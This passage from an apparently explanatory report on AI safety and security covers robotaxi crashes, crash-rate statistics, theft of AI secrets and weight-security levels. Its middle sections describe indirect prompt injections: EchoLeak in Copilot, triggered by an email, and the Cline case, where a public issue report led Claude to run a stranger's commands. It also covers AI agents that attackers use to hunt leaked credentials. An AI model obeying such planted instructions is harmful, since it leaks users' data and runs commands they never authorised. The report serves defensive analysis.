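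NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened the agency's own investigation, focuses on whether the robotaxi drove carefully enough around children and double-parked cars near a school at drop-off time, how Waymo intends its cars to behave in such places, and whether they keep to posted speed limits. NHTSA is also examining what the car did after the impact. The NTSB's March report did not determine a probable cause. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* mentioned NHTSA's investigation in November 2026 but reported no outcome.

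Waymo's car stopped and stayed put, whereas Cruise's car in San Francisco had moved off again by itself a twentieth of a second after stopping. A Waymo employee in Michigan called the emergency services and only later directed the car to move to the kerb.

### Whether an accident needs a failure

If Waymo's car was required only to obey the speed limit and brake hard as soon as a child came into view, it may have met its requirements, which would make the collision an accident without a failure. If it was required to pass a school slowly enough to stop for a child running out from between parked cars, it failed. NHTSA's questions are about which of these requirements should apply, and data from the car can't settle that.

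Simpler accidents can happen without any failure of the AI system. Waymo had reported 186 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2026 by early October, and its car was stopped in 82 of them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). Stopping in a bad place can be a failure, but a robotaxi has not failed if another driver hits it while it waits at a red light. The newspaper also describes three fatal crashes in which a Waymo car was involved but did not appear to be at fault.

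A failure can also happen without an accident. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 because they could drive past school buses with flashing red lights. In a near miss in Austin, one of them stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Most of the violations NHTSA is now reviewing happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix, though the company says it has received no citations since March 2026.

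Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues more generally in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety is a property of the whole system, and that accidents can arise from interactions among parts that all work as specified. Engineers, by contrast, have traditionally explained an accident as a chain of failures and tried to prevent the next one by making each part more reliable.

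One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999, probably because its software shut down the engines while the craft was still above the ground. The lander's legs normally produced stray signals as they unfolded during the descent, and the software's specification treated those signals as a sign of landing. The legs and the software both met their requirements, but the designers had not considered how the two would interact.

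The lander as a whole failed, since it was supposed to land. Leveson's point is therefore narrower than the one about the car at the red light. In her cases no *part* fails, although the system may. People who disagree about whether an accident involved a failure are sometimes talking about different levels of the system, so assessments should specify the level.

Cruise's crash is only partly an example, because the map was wrong and the car misclassified the impact. Pulling over after a minor collision is a sensible rule, and Koopman suggests that Cruise may have favoured it because the public had criticised its cars for blocking streets. The rule became dangerous only when combined with a method of locating impacts that could lose track of a person under the bumper.

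If Leveson is right, repairing the parts that failed is not enough to prevent accidents. With a correct map, Cruise's software would probably have classified the car's position as acceptable and kept it there. But a car in an inner lane that misclassified a collision in the same way would still have pulled over with somebody underneath. Leveson wants engineers to start with a constraint on the whole system and then ask how its parts, including the people, could violate it. Koopman proposes one that would work here: after a collision, the car must not move until the position of every vulnerable person nearby is known, including anyone who might be under it. This constraint covers the bad map, the hidden pedestrian and faults that nobody has found yet. The drawback is that cars will sometimes block a lane while they wait for a remote employee.

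Her argument implies that fixing every known failure doesn't guarantee there will be no accidents. Failures still matter, though. The dragging and the school bus violations were both failures, and fixing them makes people safer.

### How often robotaxis crash

The details of one collision cannot show whether robotaxis are more dangerous than human drivers. That comparison requires the number of crashes per mile driven. Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024 and 219 in 2025, but if its cars drove three times as far in 2025, the rate hardly changed.

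The rate also depends on which crashes one counts. More than 80 percent of Waymo's 2026 crashes in the county caused no apparent injuries. Human drivers often don't report minor bumps, but robotaxi companies must report crashes to NHTSA. Comparing all crashes would therefore make the robotaxis look worse than they are. Comparing crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags is fairer, because those are harder to overlook.

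Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, made such a comparison in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*. They took Waymo's crashes from the reports to NHTSA and covered all the miles its cars had driven without a human driver up to the end of January 2025. They compared these with human crash records for the same kinds of vehicle and road in the same areas, and counted crashes regardless of who was to blame. Per mile, Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes with a reported injury, with an airbag deployment, and with a suspected serious injury. The largest reduction was in collisions with other vehicles at intersections, where crashes with a reported injury were 96 percent less frequent (95 percent confidence interval, 87 to 99 percent). They found no crash type in which Waymo was significantly worse.

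Waymo's own employees did the study, though they used crash reports that outsiders can check. Experts quoted by the Los Angeles Times also object that the data reflect limited operating conditions. Comparing the cars with human drivers in the same areas and on the same types of road partly answers this, but a good result in sunny cities is weak evidence about driving in snow. The average for human drivers also includes drunk and exhausted ones, so a car can have a much better record than the average and still do worse than a sober, attentive person. And since companies keep changing the software, a rate measured over several years describes a mixture of versions, some of which are no longer on the road.

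Despite these objections, the method still has its main advantage, which is the large amount of driving it covers. Cruise never drove enough to give a precise estimate of how often its cars hit pedestrians. NHTSA's review found only five such collisions, three of them with injuries. If these collisions happen independently, the long-run average over the same amount of driving could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 11.7. With 500 collisions, the uncertainty would be only about 9 percent in either direction.

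Even 56.7 million miles are too few to show whether Waymo's cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. In the United States, roughly 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven. At that rate, about 0.7 deaths would be expected over Waymo's distance, with an about even chance of none. A fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to establish with 95 percent confidence that its death rate was below the human rate. A serious defect that appears only in rare situations, such as when a person is lying under the bumper, could go undetected for much of that distance.

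## A malicious attack: hidden instructions sent to AI assistants

Attackers deliberately look for rare defects that ordinary use may never expose. In January 2025, researchers at the start-up Aim Security found one, which they named EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft office programs. An outsider could have obtained a company's internal data by sending an email to an employee, who would not have had to click on anything.

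Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, broke the story on June 11, 2025, and called the flaw the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent. Strictly speaking, it was a vulnerability rather than an attack. An attacker could have exploited it, but as far as anyone knows only researchers ever did. People often use the two words interchangeably, but the difference matters when judging whether Copilot was secure at the time.

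### Why outside text can steer an assistant

When an employee asks Copilot to summarise an email, the program combines the request and the email into a single input for a language model. The model has learned to follow instructions in ordinary language, and it cannot reliably distinguish the employee's sentences from a stranger's. If the email contains an instruction, the model may act on it. Microsoft (2025) calls this indirect prompt injection. It is indirect because the attacker is not the person using the assistant, whereas someone who jailbreaks a chatbot is usually its user.

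Adir Gruss, a co-founder of Aim, told Goldman that the basic design flaw is that agents handle trusted and untrusted text together. He compared such an agent to a person who does everything he reads. Older software had a similar weakness, but programmers learned to keep a database's commands apart from the names and addresses that customers type in. Language models do not yet separate instructions from other text as firmly, though researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere are working on designs that would.

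Much of outside text's influence on a model is harmless. Microsoft points out that people give a model text so that it will affect the output, and the company counts an injection as a vulnerability only if it has a security impact, such as a leak or an action the user did not intend. Willison (2025) gives three conditions that together make a leak possible: the system can reach private data, it takes in text that an attacker may have written, and it can send information out. An office assistant that could not read mail or search files would be of little use, so the ability to send information out is often the easiest of the three to remove.

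Microsoft uses two types of defence. A *probabilistic* defence, such as a filter trained to recognise suspicious text, makes an attack less likely to succeed. A *deterministic* defence guarantees that a particular attack fails whatever the model does, for example because the surrounding program refuses to send data by a certain route. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences where possible, but says that detecting every injection with certainty is still an open research problem. It advises developers to assume that some injections will succeed and to design systems that contain the damage.

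Copilot's history supports that advice, because each repair closed one route but Copilot still had to read text from strangers. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a related flaw in the same assistant that came to light in February 2024 and that Microsoft fixed in July. That flaw still required the user to click a link. Another flaw through which Copilot could disclose information became public four months after EchoLeak did. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists it with the same severity score as EchoLeak and no known exploitation.

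### How severe was it?

EchoLeak has an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. GCVE (2025) reproduces the entry with two severity scores. Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 ("critical"), while the US National Vulnerability Database, which NIST runs, scored it 7.5 ("high").

Microsoft and NIST used the same scoring system and agreed on most points. Both judged that an attacker could work over the internet, needed no account and no help from the victim, and could do serious damage to confidentiality but none to availability. Microsoft also found a small effect on integrity and judged that an attack could reach beyond the vulnerable component to resources under separate protection. NIST disagreed on both points. The wider reach alone raises the score from 7.5 to 8.6, and the effect on integrity accounts for the rest of the difference. Microsoft's view of the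 reach seems better, since the flaw was in the assistant and the data at risk was in mailboxes and files.

"Critical" describes how bad the result could be if somebody exploited the weakness. The score doesn't depend on how many attackers, if any, have done so. The scoring system allows an adjustment when no working exploit is known and the vendor has issued a fix. Microsoft recorded both facts for EchoLeak, but they lower its score only to 8.1.

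Assessors need to estimate likelihood separately, because flaws of the same severity can have very different estimated chances of exploitation. As of November 2026, one statistical model gave EchoLeak a 7 percent chance of exploitation within 30 days. In October the same model gave the later Copilot flaw about 0.6 percent, roughly a twelfth of that, although GCVE and STAR Labs describe a vulnerability of the same type and severity. Neither figure is much use for judging the danger to a customer, because Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers and had fixed both flaws there.

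### A vulnerability without an event

Microsoft told Goldman that it had fixed EchoLeak before any customer was affected. Gruss said Copilot's default settings had left most organisations at risk until recently, but Cybersecurity Dive reports that he knew of no evidence that anyone had targeted them. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded exploitation as "none" three days after the disclosure.

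These statements are not fully independent, since all of them are probably based on what Microsoft could see. Gruss said the technique hid the source of the instructions from the user, so a victim might not have noticed the attack. Still, Microsoft's statement is fairly good evidence, because the company operates the service and knew what to look for.

If it is correct, no critical event occurred, and a definition of security as freedom from critical events, taken literally, would classify Copilot in early 2025 as secure. Hardly any security specialist would agree. Whether Copilot counts as secure under this definition depends on which of the three readings of "freedom from" one applies.

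Copilot meets the weakest standard, that no such event has happened so far. It is harder to say whether an event was improbable. Aim's team needed about three months to work out how Copilot functioned, so the chance that a criminal would find the same flaw in any given week may have been small. But that chance depended on what strangers knew and wanted. If Aim had published its findings in January, the probability of an attack would have risen sharply at once, even with no change to the software. News of a robotaxi's defect would not raise its crash rate in this way, because it does not make pedestrians more likely to fall in front of the car.

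Copilot clearly fails on the third reading, that a stated adversary cannot cause the event, because the adversary needed little more than an employee's email address. Specialists who call a system insecure usually mean that it fails in this way, which is why they don't wait for a victim before saying so.

If the third reading means that no outsider can ever influence what the model does, almost every assistant that reads outside text will fail it. A narrower and more useful claim is that someone who can send email cannot get data out by a given route, even if the model follows their instructions. A developer can sometimes guarantee that, and can estimate the probability that data gets out by the other routes.

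It seems better to call EchoLeak a near miss and to let "freedom from critical events" cover what a specified attacker could cause, as well as what has already happened. Counting the vulnerability itself as a critical event would save the broad definition, but large programs nearly always contain weaknesses that nobody has found. Most systems would then constantly be undergoing a critical event, and the number of known events would rise whenever researchers looked harder.

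Some researchers already keep the two apart when they grade evidence. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) uses four levels:

- Level A is a mechanism that researchers built and measured under controlled conditions.
- Level B is security-relevant behaviour in a real product or a released model, without proof of malicious intent.
- Level C is a confirmed incident, a malicious product or a real compromise outside the laboratory.
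- Level D is a hypothesis without a technical observation behind it.

EchoLeak seems to belong at level B. Under Matsuoka's rule, several demonstrations at the lower levels do not together count as an incident, however plausible the combination looks.

### An event with little harm

An attack on Cline, an AI tool for programmers, reached level C in February 2026. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) gives the company's account. In December 2025, Cline set up Anthropic's Claude to sort the problem reports filed on its public code page. Anyone could file a report, and Claude could run commands on the machine it was using, so a stranger could write a report that led Claude to run the stranger's commands. From there, the stranger could reach the credentials Cline used to publish new versions of its software.

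Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the weakness on January 1, 2026. Cline did nothing about it for 39 days, until Khan made it public. Within half an hour, Cline removed the automated process and began to replace its credentials, but somebody deleted the wrong one. A management page showed no active credentials for publishing, so the company thought it had finished. On February 17, eight days after Khan's disclosure, an unidentified party used the surviving credential to publish a tampered version of Cline's command-line tool, which stayed available for about eight hours.

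The tampered version installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent, on users' computers without asking. Rizwan reports that the rest of the release was unchanged and that the attacker took no user data. He rates the effect on users as low.

He gives no number of affected machines. The Hacker News (2026) reports that StepSecurity, a security company, estimated roughly 4,000 downloads, and that Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. The number of affected computers was probably below 4,000, because an automated build server may download a package many times and some copies never run. If 4,000 people had each spent 15 minutes removing the program, at $50 an hour, the loss would have been $50,000, a twentieth of the minimum for the Department of Defense's "critical" class.

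Judging these two weaknesses by the harm that followed would underrate both. EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw, was rated "critical" but had no known victims. Copilot's customers were lucky that the people who found it reported it privately and kept quiet for five months while Microsoft worked on a fix. The Cline attack may have had thousands of victims, none of them badly hurt, but Cline's defences deserve little credit for that. Whoever held the credential could just as easily have published something destructive.

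The attack on Cline also had more than one cause. An AI system made it possible by following instructions in a stranger's text, in Rizwan's account, but the attack succeeded only because the company left a warning unanswered for weeks and then deleted the wrong credential. Avižienis and colleagues would call the company's mistakes non-malicious faults. Cline has since removed the AI process and no longer uses long-lived credentials to publish this software.

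### Attacks carried out with AI

In November 2026, Microsoft described an intrusion in which the attacker used their own AI agent. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke them* (2026) reports that the agent searched public code, found a leaked credential, and used it to sign in to the victim's cloud account. Five minutes after the search began, the agent was taking data from a store of digital secrets. When some of its requests failed, it corrected them within about 28 seconds, without human help.

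This attack can work even if the victim uses no AI. The weakness here was a leaked credential, which a human intruder could also have found, though probably more slowly. GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding such leaks, tested how well an agent of the same type finds them. Its researchers planted nine credentials in a simulated code archive, some in old versions of files. The agent found eight in every run in which it investigated, including runs where the researchers requested only a general security review. The model then declined to use the credentials, so the test did not measure whether the agent could break in with them.

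Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described the wider pattern of AI-assisted attacks on November 24, 2026, in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that NCSC officials had seen "a marked rise" in these attacks since September. The attackers use software that security professionals developed for authorised use, which lets AI agents test a system's defences. They run it on cheap open models or on commercial models through illegally resold access. The results ranged from outages to compromised systems.

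The officials found that the weaknesses were not new, and thought good security practice could prevent nearly everything they had seen. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that they also think the tools give a typical attacker no new capability. The tools' advantages are speed, exhaustive searching and low cost. For now they are also noisy and therefore easy to detect, but the NCSC warns that later versions may be stealthier.

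techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them* reports a similar conclusion from the NCSC's annual review, that none of the AI use the agency observed in real attacks had enabled a new class of attack. New weaknesses of a familiar class are still possible. Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late* mentions a campaign against universities in East Asia in which, according to Amazon, the attackers discovered and exploited a previously unknown vulnerability. Installing updates promptly does not protect against such a flaw, because no update exists yet.

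The number of such attacks is uncertain. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* cites a count of 10,848 online services running these frameworks, but some may belong to legitimate testers. South Korea's financial regulator reported 40 hacking incidents for a five-week period in the autumn, but Eurasia Review cautions that nobody has established that AI was involved in all of them. Victims often have to infer from an intrusion's speed and pattern whether a person or an AI agent was choosing the steps.

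### Why one heading misleads

Both kinds are malicious attacks under the definition used here, but they have little else in common that would help someone prevent them.

| | Attack on an AI system | Attack with an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Example | EchoLeak, if somebody had exploited it | The five-minute intrusion that Microsoft described |
| Weakness | The assistant follows a stranger's text and has access to private data | Anything exposed, such as a leaked credential or outdated software |
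| Possible victims | Organisations that use the assistant, and people whose data it can reach | Any organisation with systems on the internet |
| Who can remove the weakness | The assistant's developer, and whoever sets its permissions | Mostly the victim's own technical staff |

The NCSC gives separate advice on each. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* summarises the May 2026 guidance, which advises organisations that deploy AI agents to give an agent the least access it needs for the shortest time, restrict what it can do, and keep it out of service if they cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions. The November guidance advises anyone with systems that outsiders can reach to list those systems, close or harden as many as possible, limit the rate of requests, and plant decoy credentials that no legitimate user would use, so that an intruder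 who tries them sets off an alarm.

Microsoft had to repair the EchoLeak flaw, and customers could do little except restrict what Copilot could read. But a company that has left a password in public code has to cancel the password itself, because no AI developer can do so. The developer of the attacker's model can sometimes help by training the model to refuse, as the model in GitGuardian's test did, but the attacker can switch to a more compliant model. Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference that the safeguards on older open models are easy to overcome, and that an attacker who meets a refusal can start a new session.

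A single entry for "AI attacks" in a risk assessment can therefore cause an organization to miss either attacks that use AI or attacks on its own AI. A law firm that uses no AI may put the risk at zero, although an attacker's AI agent can find its old passwords as easily as anyone else's. A hospital that reads about the rise in AI-assisted attacks may buy a filter for its chatbot, which doesn't protect an unpatched server. If the hospital instead sees that the reported attacks all used familiar weaknesses, it may update the server but overlook that its assistant reads email from strangers and can open patient records.

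Some measures help against both kinds of attack. For example, giving each account only the access it needs limits the damage from a misled assistant or a stolen password. One incident can also involve both, for example if an intruder's agent writes the text that misleads a company's assistant. An intrusion by an AI system that no human attacker directed, such as the one at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, does not fit neatly into either column.

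## Theft of secrets, data and model weights: the Google trade-secrets case and others

Exploiting EchoLeak would have been data theft, but theft does not require a software flaw. In the best-documented theft from an AI company, a Google engineer copied files that his job allowed him to read.

### Nineteen months unnoticed

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software that lets its data centres train and run large AI models. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded confidential files to a personal cloud account from May 21, 2022 to May 2, 2023. Google logged employees' file transfers and monitored some of the data leaving its network. Ding avoided immediate detection by copying text into Apple Notes on his work laptop and converting the notes to PDF files before uploading them.

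About three weeks after the first upload, the head of Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company, emailed him about a job as its chief technology officer. By the end of May 2023 he had also founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, which planned to build software for managing AI supercomputers. He did not tell Google about either company.

Google first noticed Ding's uploads in December 2023, when he uploaded more files to a second account during a trip to China. He told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his work. On December 8 he signed a statement that he had searched all his devices and accounts and permanently deleted any non-public information from Google, but more than 1,000 files were still in the first account. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* adds that he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than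 two weeks before he resigned on December 26, which means he did so after signing the statement.

Google found the older uploads around December 29, when its staff searched Ding's network history after learning that he had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. By then, 19 months had passed since the first upload and almost eight since the last. Google already had the records it needed to find the theft, but it seems to have searched them only once it had another reason to suspect him. Security video from December showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office door on three days when he was in China.

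The stolen secrets fell into seven categories, covering the designs of Google's TPU chips and GPU systems, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, and a custom network card. They did not include any model weights.

Estimates of how much was taken vary. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, from March 2024, mentions more than 500 files, the later indictment mentions more than 1,000, and the evidence at trial came to more than 2,000 pages. The differences matter little in judging how serious the theft was, because a few pages of a chip's specification can be worth more than a thousand pages of meeting notes.

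### The verdict and the sentence

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Both sets of charges concerned the same files, but economic espionage requires the thief to intend or know that a foreign government will benefit.

Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions on August 20 but let the seven theft convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Ding had told a Chinese government talent programme that his product would help China's computing infrastructure reach an international level, but he applied to it in late 2023, months after the uploads in the charges. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes Chhabria's conclusion that by then Ding had developed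 "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", which is different from wanting to help it. The judge also saw no sign that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government.

On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months in prison minus one day, followed by two years of supervised release. Prosecutors had asked for nearly six years, according to Atkins (2026), in *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*. The defence had asked for three months of home confinement. Ding must also pay a fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* gives the fine as $25,000, but Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives it as $2,500. He is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned his business network, which consists of five Chinese entities according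 to Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

The standard sentencing range was zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, and the judge went above it because he thought it did not reflect the seriousness of what Ding had done. Federal guidelines for theft depend heavily on the size of the victim's loss, so a range this low suggests that the court could attribute little measurable loss to the theft. This is not surprising, since Google kept all its documents and its data centres kept running.

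It is also unclear whether anyone used the secrets. Ding told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026), his lawyers argued at trial that prosecutors had no evidence he meant to use any of the documents for his company or for the Chinese government. They later told the judge that the company, Zhisuan, was defunct. If no copy survives elsewhere, Google may have suffered little damage beyond the cost of the investigation. The theft was complete as soon as Ding copied the files, but whether it was a critical event depends on what happened to the copies.

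The espionage ruling changes Google's threat model more than it changes the loss. For a year and a half, Google's controls missed file copying by an engineer who wanted to start a company. An engineer working for a foreign intelligence service may copy the same files, but is likely to have training, money and help.

### Training data: the breach at Mercor

Mercor is a start-up that hires doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In the spring of 2026 it confirmed a security breach. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, traces the breach to LiteLLM, a free software library that programmers use to connect their applications to AI services. A group called TeamPCP had planted code in LiteLLM that collected passwords and other credentials. The maintainers removed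 the code within hours of its discovery, but Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected.

An extortion gang called Lapsus$ then claimed to have Mercor's data and published samples that appeared to include internal messages and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The amount taken is uncertain. Nolan reports that the gang claimed to have up to four terabytes, while The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM* puts the claim at hundreds of gigabytes. Mercor did not answer questions about the claim or how the gang got in.

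The breach is confirmed, but the theft of training data is only probable. Reports that the thieves had taken customers' datasets and details of the customers' secret projects were still unconfirmed in April 2026. But the automatically generated summary in *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026), an entry in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, presents the exposure of training information as fact.

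Meta paused its work with Mercor after the breach, and The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic, also customers, had begun investigations. The data matters to these companies because it reveals their plans. If a company pays a hundred tax lawyers to write problems and mark the answers, a competitor could learn from the files which skill the company is trying to teach its model and what it considers a good answer.

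PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026) reported at least seven class actions alleging that the breach also exposed contractors' recorded job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of their computers. Mercor disputes the claims. Contractors cannot replace their facial data after a leak the way a company can stop using a leaked training method. An assessment that considers only the data's value to AI companies would leave out the harm to contractors.

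The Mercor case also shows how one attack can lead to many thefts. TeamPCP may not have been targeting Mercor when it altered LiteLLM. A data supplier can lose its data this way even if it knows of nobody who would want to attack it specifically.

### A leak without a thief

On March 31, 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code. A routine release included a source map, a debugging file that lets a reader reconstruct a program's original code from the compressed version that users receive. The file exposed about half a million lines of code, and copies spread online within hours. Anthropic attributed the mistake to human error in packaging the release and said that no customer data or credentials had leaked.

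The first people to download the leaked file got it from Anthropic itself, and nobody broke in. Under this report's definitions, the leak was a failure of the release process, and also an accident if the loss of secrecy was substantial enough to count. It was not a theft, although some people who later copied the code may have infringed copyright.

An accidental leak can harm the owner more than a theft. Ding's files went to a few accounts that the FBI could search, while Claude Code's source became available to anyone, including competitors. A court can order a thief not to use a trade secret, but information generally stops being a trade secret once it is public. Anthropic could ask websites to remove copies, but it could not ask the people who had already saved copies on their own computers.

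One advantage of an accidental leak is that the owner usually finds out. Anthropic knew the same day which files were public and could look for weaknesses that the code revealed. Google didn't know for 19 months that it had anything to respond to. A company might reasonably prefer accidental publication to secret copying if the file contained a password, which it could change at once, but prefer secret copying if the file described a method that only a few competitors could use.

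Accidental leaks and theft also need different remedies. A check that blocks releases containing unexpected files would have prevented the Claude Code leak, but it would not have stopped Ding from copying files. An assessor who lists only theft may therefore overlook accidental release, the most ordinary way to lose a secret. It helps to record the loss ("source code is no longer secret") separately from the cause ("packaging mistake" or "employee copied files").

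### Why theft has its own category

Theft belongs in a separate category from other malicious attacks mainly because the usual ways to notice an attack and recover from it do not work for theft.

After the theft, Google still had every file and had lost only the assurance that nobody else had them, although The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* describes the material as "still gone" whichever law applies. The theft didn't crash or overload a server, so the monitoring that alerts engineers to those problems didn't detect it.

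A company's record of no known thefts is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose that each year there is a 10 percent chance that someone steals a certain file, and that the company notices half of such thefts. Over three years, it has an 86 percent chance of noticing none. But about 15 percent of companies that notice none will have had the file stolen. A company that has noticed no fires over the same period can be much more confident that it had none.

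Theft is also harder to recover from than a destructive attack. A company can get past the worst of a destructive attack by restoring its systems from a backup, but a backup cannot restore secrecy. Google asked Ding to sign a statement that he had deleted everything, as many employers would, but the statement turned out to be worthless. Even a thief who has deleted every copy cannot prove it, because a copy could be anywhere. Most of the effort to prevent harm therefore has to come before the theft.

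These reasons are strong, but they are not unique to AI and do not apply to every theft. Lapsus$ announced what it had taken because extortion only works if the victim knows about the theft. Other attacks can be as quiet as theft, such as when an intruder plants software and waits. An organisation that keeps "theft" and "malicious attack" as separate entries can most simply avoid counting an event twice by using one for the break-in and the other for what the intruder can do with the copy.

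### Why weights matter most

What a thief can do depends on how much work remains after the theft.

| What leaves the company | Example | What the holder still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Designs for chips and data centres | Ding's files | Factories to make the chips, a data centre, training data, and a model |
| Training data | Mercor, if the reports are right | Computing power and skill to train a model |
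| Source code of a product | Claude Code | A model to run behind it |
| Model weights | No confirmed theft of a leading closed model | Enough chips to run the model |

Training a leading model may cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Anyone who has the weights and suitable chips can run the model without paying for that training. They can also run it without the developer's protections, because the developer can block accounts, filter requests and monitor for misuse only when people use the model on its servers. A thief can also retrain the model to answer questions it used to refuse, which takes far less computing power than the original training.

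Model weights take up a lot of storage, but a thief with a fast connection can still copy them quickly. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, half of what Lapsus$ claims to have taken from Mercor. Copying it at 10 gigabits per second would take about 27 minutes. If the company limits outgoing traffic from the servers that hold the weights to 10 megabits per second, the same copy takes more than 18 days, which gives security staff time to notice. Anthropic announced limits of this kind in 2025. They can slow the theft of weights without blocking normal use because a model's answers are tiny by comparison. They would not have stopped Ding, whose 2,000 pages of documents would fit in one or two emails.

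There is a case for worrying more about methods than weights. A stolen model goes out of date as better ones appear, whereas a competitor who learns how to train models more cheaply can apply that to every later model. Methods are also harder to guard, because engineers have to understand them and take that understanding along when they change jobs. Nobody can memorise a trillion numbers. For competition between companies, this argument seems right. For misuse it does not, because a group that wants help with a weapon needs one sufficiently capable model and probably could not train its own, whatever it read. (A competitor can also imitate a model by training on its answers, without taking the weights at all.)

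As of December 2026, no theft of the weights of a leading developer's closed model appears to have been publicly confirmed. The nearest cases are leaks by people who had received the weights legitimately. In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them on a public forum. In January 2024, the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older model. These leaks are weak evidence of how well companies guard weights they mean to keep secret, because both companies had already shared the weights with outsiders, and Meta published the weights of later LLaMA models itself.

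The lack of a confirmed case is only modest evidence that no theft has occurred. A careful state agency would not announce a theft, a victim might not know about it, and a company that did know might have commercial reasons to keep quiet. Where the law requires a report, it goes to the authorities, who need not publish it.

### How strong does the protection have to be?

The most widely used scale for ranking attackers who try to steal model weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND. The report identifies 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing staff to exploiting unknown software flaws, and defines five security levels. A company reaches a level if it could probably stop an operation of the corresponding size.

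| Level | Attacker | People | Time | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | 1 | Several days | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional who takes easy opportunities | 1 | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicate, or an insider | 10 | Several months | $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agency, in a routine operation | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable state agencies, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

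The numbers are rough comparisons, and attackers at the higher levels also use infrastructure they built earlier. Nevo and colleagues recommend keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, giving fewer people access, and planning for insider threats. They judged that no company could reach level 5 at the time, and that getting there would take years of work and help from national security agencies.

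The Ding case shows a problem with the third level, which groups insiders with criminal syndicates. Ding had no team and, as far as anyone knows, no budget. His job at Google already gave him most of what an outside group would spend months and money to get, such as access to the network and knowledge of where to find the right files. Headcount and budget are therefore poor measures of how dangerous an insider is. Weights are easier to protect from insiders than design documents are, because engineers must read the documents to do their work but can usually run a model without being able to copy it.

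Companies have used the levels to decide how much protection a model needs as it becomes more capable. Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 recommended level 2 for models that could give substantial help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, and higher levels for models that could greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic described a similar standard in different terms when it tightened security for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It aimed to stop criminal groups and most other non-state attackers, but not sophisticated insiders or states that target the company specifically.

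The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code that companies can follow to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, describes nearly the same attacker as RAND's third level. Companies that sign its safety chapter set a security goal that covers outside non-state attackers, among others. The glossary describes these outside attackers as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation, with substantial attack infrastructure but no existing access to the company. The Code treats insiders separately, which avoids the difficulty with RAND's third level.

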